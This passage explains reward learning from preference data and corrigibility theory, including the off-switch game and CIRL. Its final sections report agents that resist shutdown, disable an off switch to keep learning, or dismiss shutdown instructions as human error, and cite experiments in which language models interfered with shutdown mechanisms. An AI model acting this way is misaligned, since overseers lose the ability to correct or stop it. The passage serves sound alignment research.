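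$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_1 + w_2,\, w_1 - w_2) = \mathrm{Var}(w_1) - \mathrm{Var}(w_2) = 0.$$

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so learning the difference doesn't change the observer's belief about the sum. After a million trades, that belief still has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.8.

The standard deviations of the separate weights can overstate what the observer has learned. Each falls from 2 to 1.4, because each weight is half the sum plus or minus half the difference. The observer has to look at the correlation between the weights, which is now 1, to see that the sum is as uncertain as before.

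If the prior is more certain about one weight than the other, the covariance is not zero, and learning the difference changes the belief about the sum. The table shows the result of unlimited one-for-one trades under three priors, all with a mean of 2 for both weights. The last column gives the probability that the person would benefit from gaining three units of income and losing five units of free time.

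| Prior standard deviations (income, free time) | Estimated weights | Standard deviation of each | Three-for-five offer is a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | (2.5, 1.5) | 1.4 | 50% |
| 0.2 and 2 | (2, 1) | 0.2 | 99% |
| 2 and 0.2 | (3, 2) | 0.2 | 1% |

The last two priors give precise estimates but opposite decisions from the same data. All the precision about the separate weights comes from the prior. Relying on the prior is reasonable if the observer knows the income weight from an earlier study, but not if 0.2 was a default setting in the software.

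A *regularized* fit, which adds a penalty for large weights, can hide the problem because it gives a single estimate. With a small penalty on $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the fit picks the point closest to zero among all the weights that differ by 1. That point is (0.5, −0.5), which would mean that the person dislikes free time. If the analyst measures free time in units half as large, the estimate becomes (0.2, −0.8) in the original units, even though the choices are the same. Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily help. An algorithm that starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to fit one-for-one trades raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other, so it also ends at (0.5, −0.5).

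With two weights, the analyst would probably notice the negative value of free time. Reward models for language models have far more weights. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B. Nobody could spot an arbitrary combination among so many weights by eye.

### Checking the fit

The first thing to check is the rank of the *information matrix*, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their estimates. In the logit model, an offer that changes the features by $\Delta x$ and has acceptance probability $P$ adds $P(1-P)\,\Delta x\,\Delta x^{\top}$ to this matrix. For $n$ one-for-one trades with a 73% acceptance rate, the matrix is

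$$0.197\,n\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The information matrix has eigenvalues of $0.39n$ for the difference between the weights and 0 for their sum. If the true weights are (3, 2), adding twenty income-only offers raises the rank to 2, but the smaller eigenvalue is still only about 0.45 and each weight has a standard error of about 1. Analysts should check the size of the eigenvalues as well as the rank. They should also compute the matrix without any prior or penalty, which would make every eigenvalue positive even if the data did not identify the weights.

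The rank check assumes the model is correct and counts a copied answer as new information. It also covers only small changes around one estimate. For example, if the model allows negative sensitivity, the matrix can have full rank at weights of (3, 2) even though weights of (−3, −2), with the sign of the sensitivity reversed, fit equally well.

The next check is whether the method recovers known weights from simulated data. The analyst picks some weights, simulates choices for the real set of offers, fits the model and compares the estimate with the weights used. With one-for-one trades and the penalty on squared weights, data simulated from (3, 2) and from (2, 1) both give an estimate of (0.5, −0.5), so the failure is obvious. However, an analyst who simulated only from (0.5, −0.5) would see perfect recovery. The chosen weights should therefore differ from the values that the prior or penalty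 favours.

Repeating the simulation many times also shows whether 95% intervals contain the true values 95% of the time. This can expose programming errors and samples too small for the usual formulas. But simulation can't reveal a mistake that the simulator shares with the fitted model. If each simulated person's answers are independent of one another, the intervals will look correct even when they would contain the true value only 75% of the time for real people. Giving the simulated people tastes that persist across questions would reveal the problem.

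Refitting with a different prior shows how much of the answer comes from the prior. Moving both prior means from 2 to 3 in the first row of the table changes the estimate from (2.5, 1.5) to (3.5, 2.5), while the difference between the two components stays at 1. An estimate can also change with the prior because the sample is small, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with half the data. More data reduces the effect of the prior on identified quantities but not on unidentified ones.

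The new prior has to favour a different point. Doubling a small penalty on the squared weights doesn't do this, so the estimate stays at about (0.5, −0.5). Changing the prior also can't reveal dependence between choices or a wrong noise model, because every fit makes the same assumptions about both.

The last check is for dependence, and it resamples whole people instead of single answers. The analyst draws 1,000 people at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers of each person drawn, and refits the model. The spread of the estimates over many such samples gives the standard error. For the average acceptance rate, it would be about 0.6 percentage points, whereas resampling single answers would give 0.35. Squaring the ratio of these two standard errors recovers the design effect of 2.9, without any model of how a person's answers depend on one another.

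This method needs a reasonably large number of people who are independent of each other, and every draw reproduces any bias those people share. It can also make unidentified quantities look precisely estimated. With the penalty on squared weights, the two estimated weights sum to zero in every draw, so the estimated standard error of their sum is zero. The rank check should therefore come first.

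*Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows that the choice of what to resample matters. Three raters each judged 81 comparisons between the outputs of ten systems. The analysis resampled the 39 source videos, keeping all three raters' judgements for each video together. The resulting intervals therefore include uncertainty from the choice of videos but not from the choice of raters, as the paper acknowledges. All three raters agreed on the direction of only 31 comparisons, so a different group might have produced quite different scores. Three raters are too few to measure this variation well by resampling them, so the study would need more raters.

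### Confidence intervals for learned rewards

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive intervals for rewards learned from annotators who differ in reliability. They assume that everyone shares one reward function, a weighted sum of known features, and that the log-odds of choosing answer 1 over answer 0 are

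$$\sigma(x)\,(r_1 - r_0).$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is a sensitivity that depends on the annotator's recorded characteristics, such as age and education. Fixing part of $\sigma$ in advance sets the scale of the rewards.

Their algorithm alternates between improving the reward weights and improving the sensitivities. They prove that, with enough data and a good starting point, the error in the weights is approximately normal. For an answer with features $\phi$, the 95% interval is

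$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi^{\top}S\,\phi}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $S$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the weights, before division by $n$. It includes the extra uncertainty from having to estimate the sensitivities. The proof assumes that comparisons are independent and that the information matrix has full rank.

In simulations that satisfied these assumptions, the intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time for the weights and 92% to 95% of the time for the rewards of particular answers. Liu and colleagues then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers by language models. Each person contributed about 28 comparisons on average, and the method doesn't account for correlation between them. The comparisons also came from scores that people gave to several answers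 at once, so if someone scored A above B and B above C, the comparison of A with C follows from the other two.

Correlation between a person's choices applies in full to the uncertainty about the effects of personal characteristics, because those characteristics are the same in all of that person's comparisons. If the correlation were 0.1, the intervals for these effects should be nearly twice as wide as reported. The interval for the effect of fluent English on sensitivity, reported as 0.004 to 0.014, would then extend down to about zero.

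The interval for the difference between two rewards has a separate problem. When two language models wrote the answers, Liu and colleagues treat the estimated rewards as independent and add their variances. But both estimates use the same learned weights, so their errors are usually correlated. Suppose there are two features, each weight has an independent standard error of 0.1, and the answers have features (5, 1) and (5, 0). Adding the variances gives a standard error of 0.71 for the difference, but the correct value is 0.1 because the first feature cancels. The general formula uses the difference between the two feature vectors in place of $\phi$.

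This may have affected their illustrative comparison of two language models on 805 prompts. They counted a difference as a tie when its interval included zero, and one model won 50.4% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. Intervals that are too wide create extra ties and push this figure towards 50%, so it is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) estimates scores that are functions of the choice probabilities, such as win rates, so it doesn't have to assume a linear reward. A flexible model first predicts the probabilities. The method then corrects the score using the model's errors on the observed choices, giving more weight to errors that affect the score more. The paper proves that the corrected estimate is approximately normal, which gives valid confidence intervals under standard assumptions. The choice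 probabilities determine the score, so the observer doesn't have to identify a utility function, but the score may not measure anyone's utility.

The error of such an estimator is approximately an average of one contribution per observation, so an analyst can allow for dependence by summing each person's contributions before calculating the variance. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) does this for the average rating of a language model when users leave some answers unrated. The method combines a model of the ratings with a model of who gives them, and its estimate converges to the true average if either model is correct.

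The method allows any dependence between ratings from the same user, but assumes that different users are independent and that the recorded information explains which ratings are missing. It also requires the square of the largest number of answers from any one user to be small compared with the total number of answers. With 20 answers from each of 1,000 people, this ratio is $400/20{,}000 = 0.02$, but a single user with 200 of the 20,000 answers would raise it to 2. The method estimates an average rating, not a reward function. Finding intervals for learned rewards that remain valid when annotators differ and earlier answers determine later questions is a largely open problem, according to the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues.

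When the data are sequences of actions, the observer can treat each whole sequence as one observation, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) do in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They use the fact that the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward function that explains the behaviour. Every other reward function that explains it differs from this one only by potential shaping, so the difference in value between two policies is identified even though the reward function is not.

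In this example, the person who works late on 73% of rested days and 27% of tired days starts rested and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the rewards are the logarithms of the choice probabilities, working late every day gives −0.31 on the first day and −1.31 on every later day, while going home every day gives −1.31 every day. Always working late is therefore worth 1 more than always going home. The reward function in which being rested is worth 2 more than being tired gives the same difference.

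The interval for this difference narrows as the observer collects more sequences. It assumes that the sequences are independent and come from one shared policy, that the noise is Gumbel and independent at each step, and that the observer knows the discount factor. If 100 people supply ten sequences each, lasting differences between people violate the independence assumption, and the observer again has fewer than 1,000 independent observations.

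Van der Laan and colleagues also derive intervals for the reward function itself, but only after normalizing it, for example by setting the reward for going home to zero in both states. If that assumption is false, more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

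## Choosing further questions and acting before the answer is complete

When several utility functions still fit the data, an agent can ask another question or act on what it already knows. Which is better depends on whether those functions lead to different choices in the decision it faces.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose one-for-one trades have left two equally likely weightings of a person's income and free time, (3, 2) and (2, 1). The agent can accept a job for the person that lowers income by 3 units and adds 5 units of free time. The job is worth $-9 + 10 = 1$ under (3, 2) and $-6 + 5 = -1$ under (2, 1), so accepting it immediately is worth 0 on average, the same as refusing. If the agent could learn the weights first, it would accept only if the job was a gain, which is worth 0.5 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 minus the utility lost by asking.

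The same ambiguity doesn't matter for a job that costs 1 unit of income and adds 3 of free time. That job is worth 3 under one weighting and 1 under the other, so the agent should accept it without asking. Asking is also worth less when the agent is already fairly sure. If (3, 2) is 90% likely, accepting the first job has an expected value of 0.8, and learning the weights first raises this only to 0.9.

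### Finding a question that separates the candidates

To choose a question, the agent can look for two utility functions that fit the data but recommend different actions, and then for an observation that they predict differently. In the job example, accepting only after a "yes" is worth half the gap between the acceptance rates under the two weightings:

| Offer in the question | Accepts under (3, 2) | Accepts under (2, 1) | Value of one answer |
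|---|---|---|---|
| +1 income, −1 free time | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| +1 income | 95% | 88% | 0.04 |
| −3 income, +5 free time | 73% | 27% | 0.23 |
| −6 income, +10 free time | 88% | 12% | 0.38 |

Adding either of the middle two offers to the one-for-one trades would satisfy the rank condition, but an answer about the job itself is about six times as useful as an answer about income alone. Doubling the job's size makes the weightings easier to tell apart because the noise stays the same. This assumes that utility is still a weighted sum when the changes are larger.

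Repeating the one-for-one trade can't help, because both weightings give each answer the same probability, so the odds between them stay even. An agent that asks whichever question has the least predictable answer could still choose this trade, because it is less sure of the answer (73% yes) than it is for the income-only offer (about 92% yes). But only the answer to the income-only offer contains information about the weights. If no offer of the current kind separates the candidates, the agent needs a different kind of data, such as three-way choices, repeated answers from the same person or an "I can't choose" button.

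### Choosing the environments a person acts in

When the choices are sequences of actions, the learner can ask a new question by changing the environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an animal that always takes a shortest path through a maze to square x. The animal may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths. The learner can distinguish these explanations by moving the walls. Suppose the animal settles at y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. With a discount factor of 0.8, y must then be worth at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, of what x is worth.

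Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity arises because the reward function can be shifted and scaled freely, and because a constant reward fits any optimal behaviour. *Experimental* ambiguity remains only because the learner hasn't yet tried an environment that would resolve it.

A learner who can set the transition probabilities freely can provably remove all the experimental ambiguity. The learner first finds the best state by pairing up the states and letting the person either stay in one or move to the other. The learner tests all the pairs at once in each environment, which halves the number of candidates. The learner finds the worst state in the same way.

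In every other state, the person then chooses between staying for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method, applied to all the states at once, with utility 0 for the worst state and 1 for the best. The learner adjusts $\alpha$ after each answer and halves the remaining range.

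The number of environments needed grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough: 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 to place the others between them. The number is small partly because each environment reveals a choice in every state.

Most learners can't change an environment so freely. When the learner can choose only from a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose picking the one that would rule out the most reward functions in the worst case, and repeating this after each observation. If the best possible strategy could rule out some share of the reward functions with 10 environments, their method needs at most $10\ln(1/0.01) \approx 46$ environments to come within one percentage point of that share.

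They tested the approach on simulated 10-by-10 mazes with rewards of 0, 1 and 10. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward was above 5 even for the best maze and settings they tried. They report that choosing further mazes by their method identified the rewards effectively.

These guarantees assume that the person always acts optimally and has the same reward function in every environment. If a state is worth 0.7 and the person wrongly takes the gamble even once, when $\alpha = 0.5$, the learner will consider only values below 0.5 from then on, so it can't find the true value. Repeating each test would protect against random mistakes but not against a consistent bias. The unrestricted version is also unrealistic for people, since nobody can offer them gambles between the best and worst situations of their lives.

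### Acting on what remains

Sometimes the agent has to act before it can ask another question. Suppose it now thinks the weights (3, 2) are 80% likely, and it can also accept a half-size version of the job. *Regret* is how much lower an option's value is than that of the best option under the same weights.

| Option | Value under (3, 2) | Value under (2, 1) | Average value | Worst value | Largest regret |
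|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half-size job | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full job | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises expected utility accepts the full job. The main objection is that this decision depends on the prior, since both weightings fit the data equally well and the data therefore can't support the figure of 80%. Averaging also requires a common scale for the two utility functions. The size of the noise provides one here, but without it the second function could just as well be multiplied by ten, which would change the average value of the full job from 0.6 to −1.2.

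An agent that maximises the worst-case value makes no change. It doesn't need probabilities, but one far-fetched candidate can make it reject an action that would almost certainly help. The agent may do nothing useful unless it has good reason to exclude extreme candidates.

An agent that minimises its largest regret accepts the half-size job. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on options the agent wouldn't choose. Suppose someone also offers a double-size job, worth 2 or −2. The largest regret is now 1.5 for the half-size job, 1 for the full job and 2 for the other two options. The agent therefore switches to the full job, although it has learned nothing about the person.

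Other rules only narrow the choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes two for choosing with several utility functions. *Maximality* keeps every option that no other option beats under all the functions, so here it keeps all three options. *E-admissibility* keeps only options that are best under at least one function, so it excludes the half-size job.

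The agent could also defer to the person, but people get tired of answering questions and make mistakes. Eckersley warns in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that human supervisors often miss important ethical principles, and that a chain of their decisions can have bad consequences. Eckersley lists other responses to an uncertain objective, such as choosing at random or searching for a clearly better option, and considers none of them ideal. Searching works well if it finds such an option. For example, a job that cost 3 units of income and added 7 of free time would be worth 5 or 1, so every rule above would prefer it to the other options.

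### Why uncertainty supports deference

An agent that is uncertain about someone's utility function has a reason to let that person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show this with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give the person a chance to switch it off. Let $U$ be the value of the plan to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. If the person allows the plan exactly when it is a gain, deferring is worth

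$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0).$$

Deferring is therefore never worse than the other options, and is better if the robot thinks the plan could be either a gain or a loss. For the job with equal odds, the advantage is 0.5, the same as the value of asking.

The argument requires the person's decision to depend on $U$. If the robot switched off at random, as it might after a lightning strike, deferring would never be better than the best of the other options. People's decisions are usually somewhere in between. With logit noise, the person judges the full job correctly 73% of the time:

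| Agent's confidence that the job is a gain | Accept at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to someone who is right 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The agent should defer only while it is less sure of itself than the person is reliable, which here means while its confidence is below 73%. A completely certain agent has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

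When the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that the advantage of deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the plan, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow $U$. The second term is the loss that random overruling at the same rate would cause.

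In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Too much uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible.

False certainty has the opposite effect. If the agent is 90% sure that the job is a gain, a refusal lowers its confidence only to 77%. It would accept the job whatever the person answered, so it has no reason to ask. An agent that mistakes ten copies of one relative's remark for independent reports can be 99.9% sure when it should be 67% sure. It will accept the job at once when it should have let the person decide.

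The way an agent collects data can also weaken its reason to defer. If it forces people to choose between options they can't compare, their choices look noisy, and the agent may trust their judgement less even if they are perfectly consistent about the options they can compare. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an agent will remain under the supervision of an imperfectly rational person only if it models its own uncertainty about that person's utility, rather than relying on a single best estimate.

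### When the decision repeats

The off-switch game has one round, and the agent loses nothing by deferring to the person. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines what happens without these assumptions. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game in which a person and an agent share a utility function that only the person knows. *Corrigibility* means a willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

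*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a game with 100 rounds in which the agent proposes one of two actions and the person tells it to shut down. The agent concludes that the proposed action is harmful but that the other might still be useful, so it stays on to propose the other in the next round. A "wait" button helps because it lets the person reject one action without ending the game, so the agent can take a shutdown instruction as a judgement on both actions.

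If giving feedback takes effort, the agent will skip questions whose answers are worth less than that effort. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be almost useless. But long plans are harder for people to judge, so if the robot asks only about those, people's mistakes will weaken its reason to defer. According to the essay, these agents often still behave cautiously, for instance by pausing instead of carrying out a plan the person has rejected.

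### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Another objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that the agent may prefer to learn what it can from people and then act without them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

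Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an agent that gives equal probability to three utility functions. The agent starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that one of the other two must be correct. Suppose its best compromise between those two is worth 4 under either of them, while people acting without the agent would achieve 6. The agent should then let the programmers shut it down. But it would prefer to avoid shutdown if it could then find out which function is correct and achieve 10.

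Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision about the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't solve the problem. If people's behaviour depends on the correct utility function, the agent can learn from watching them. If it doesn't, the agent has no reason to think that they would do better. Once no further observation can help, the agent maximises the average

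$$\sum_i P(i)\,U_i,$$

which is itself a fixed utility function. An agent that can foresee this may resist shutdown even before it has finished learning.

Losing the reason to defer would be harmless if the agent had learned the right utility function. Arbital accepts this, but argues that nobody knows how to specify a starting point from which an agent would reliably learn it. The objection is therefore strongest when the data leave part of the utility function unidentified and the prior fills the gap wrongly. An agent that had seen only one-for-one trades would still have a reason to ask about the job, because the answer to a new kind of question could change its estimate of the utility function. It would lose that reason if it wrongly believed that the trades had already given it enough information.

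### When the model is wrong

An agent can ask many questions and still act against the answers if its model excludes the person's true weights. Suppose the true weights are (2, 1), but the agent considers only (3, 2) and (4, 3). Both fit the one-for-one trades, and the job is worth 1 under the first and 3 under the second. The person refuses the job 73% of the time. The agent treats these refusals as noise, becomes certain that the weights are (3, 2), and still accepts the job.

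The warning sign is that (3, 2) predicts refusals only 27% of the time. An agent that compared its predictions with the answers would discover the mismatch, but it would need a rule for what to do next, such as leaving things as they are until someone revises the model.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which such an error is disastrous. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs the gains in the other cases.

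Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it. Under its faulty reward function, shutting down is never the better choice, so the robot attributes the instruction to human error. As Carey explains, the earlier theorems don't apply because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct given the evidence.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey, the person can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot ignores the advice. This yields 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot may find a way to avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works. If the designers reward the robot for shutting down, even one without the fault might shut down when nobody wants it to.

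Carey also discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the agent obeys for a fixed number of steps and then checks whether its model predicts the person's instructions. This check could catch the error about the job, but not errors that appear only in new situations. Carey warns that an agent protected against some kinds of model error can still resist correction when its model has other kinds.

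Some researchers therefore try to make agents accept correction for reasons other than uncertainty. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that a partly trained agent often has a reason to avoid further training, because keeping its current goal usually helps it achieve that goal. Hudson proposes constructing goals that don't create this incentive. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses several reward functions in a strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety requirements.

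Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority over other tasks. They cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Those experiments didn't test the off-switch theorem, which concerns agents that try to maximise a person's utility and know they are uncertain about it.

Strict priority means that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying a shutdown instruction. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would find this priority hard to learn from preference data. Any finite set of choices that fits strict priority also fits a very large but finite weight on obedience, so designers would have to build the priority in.
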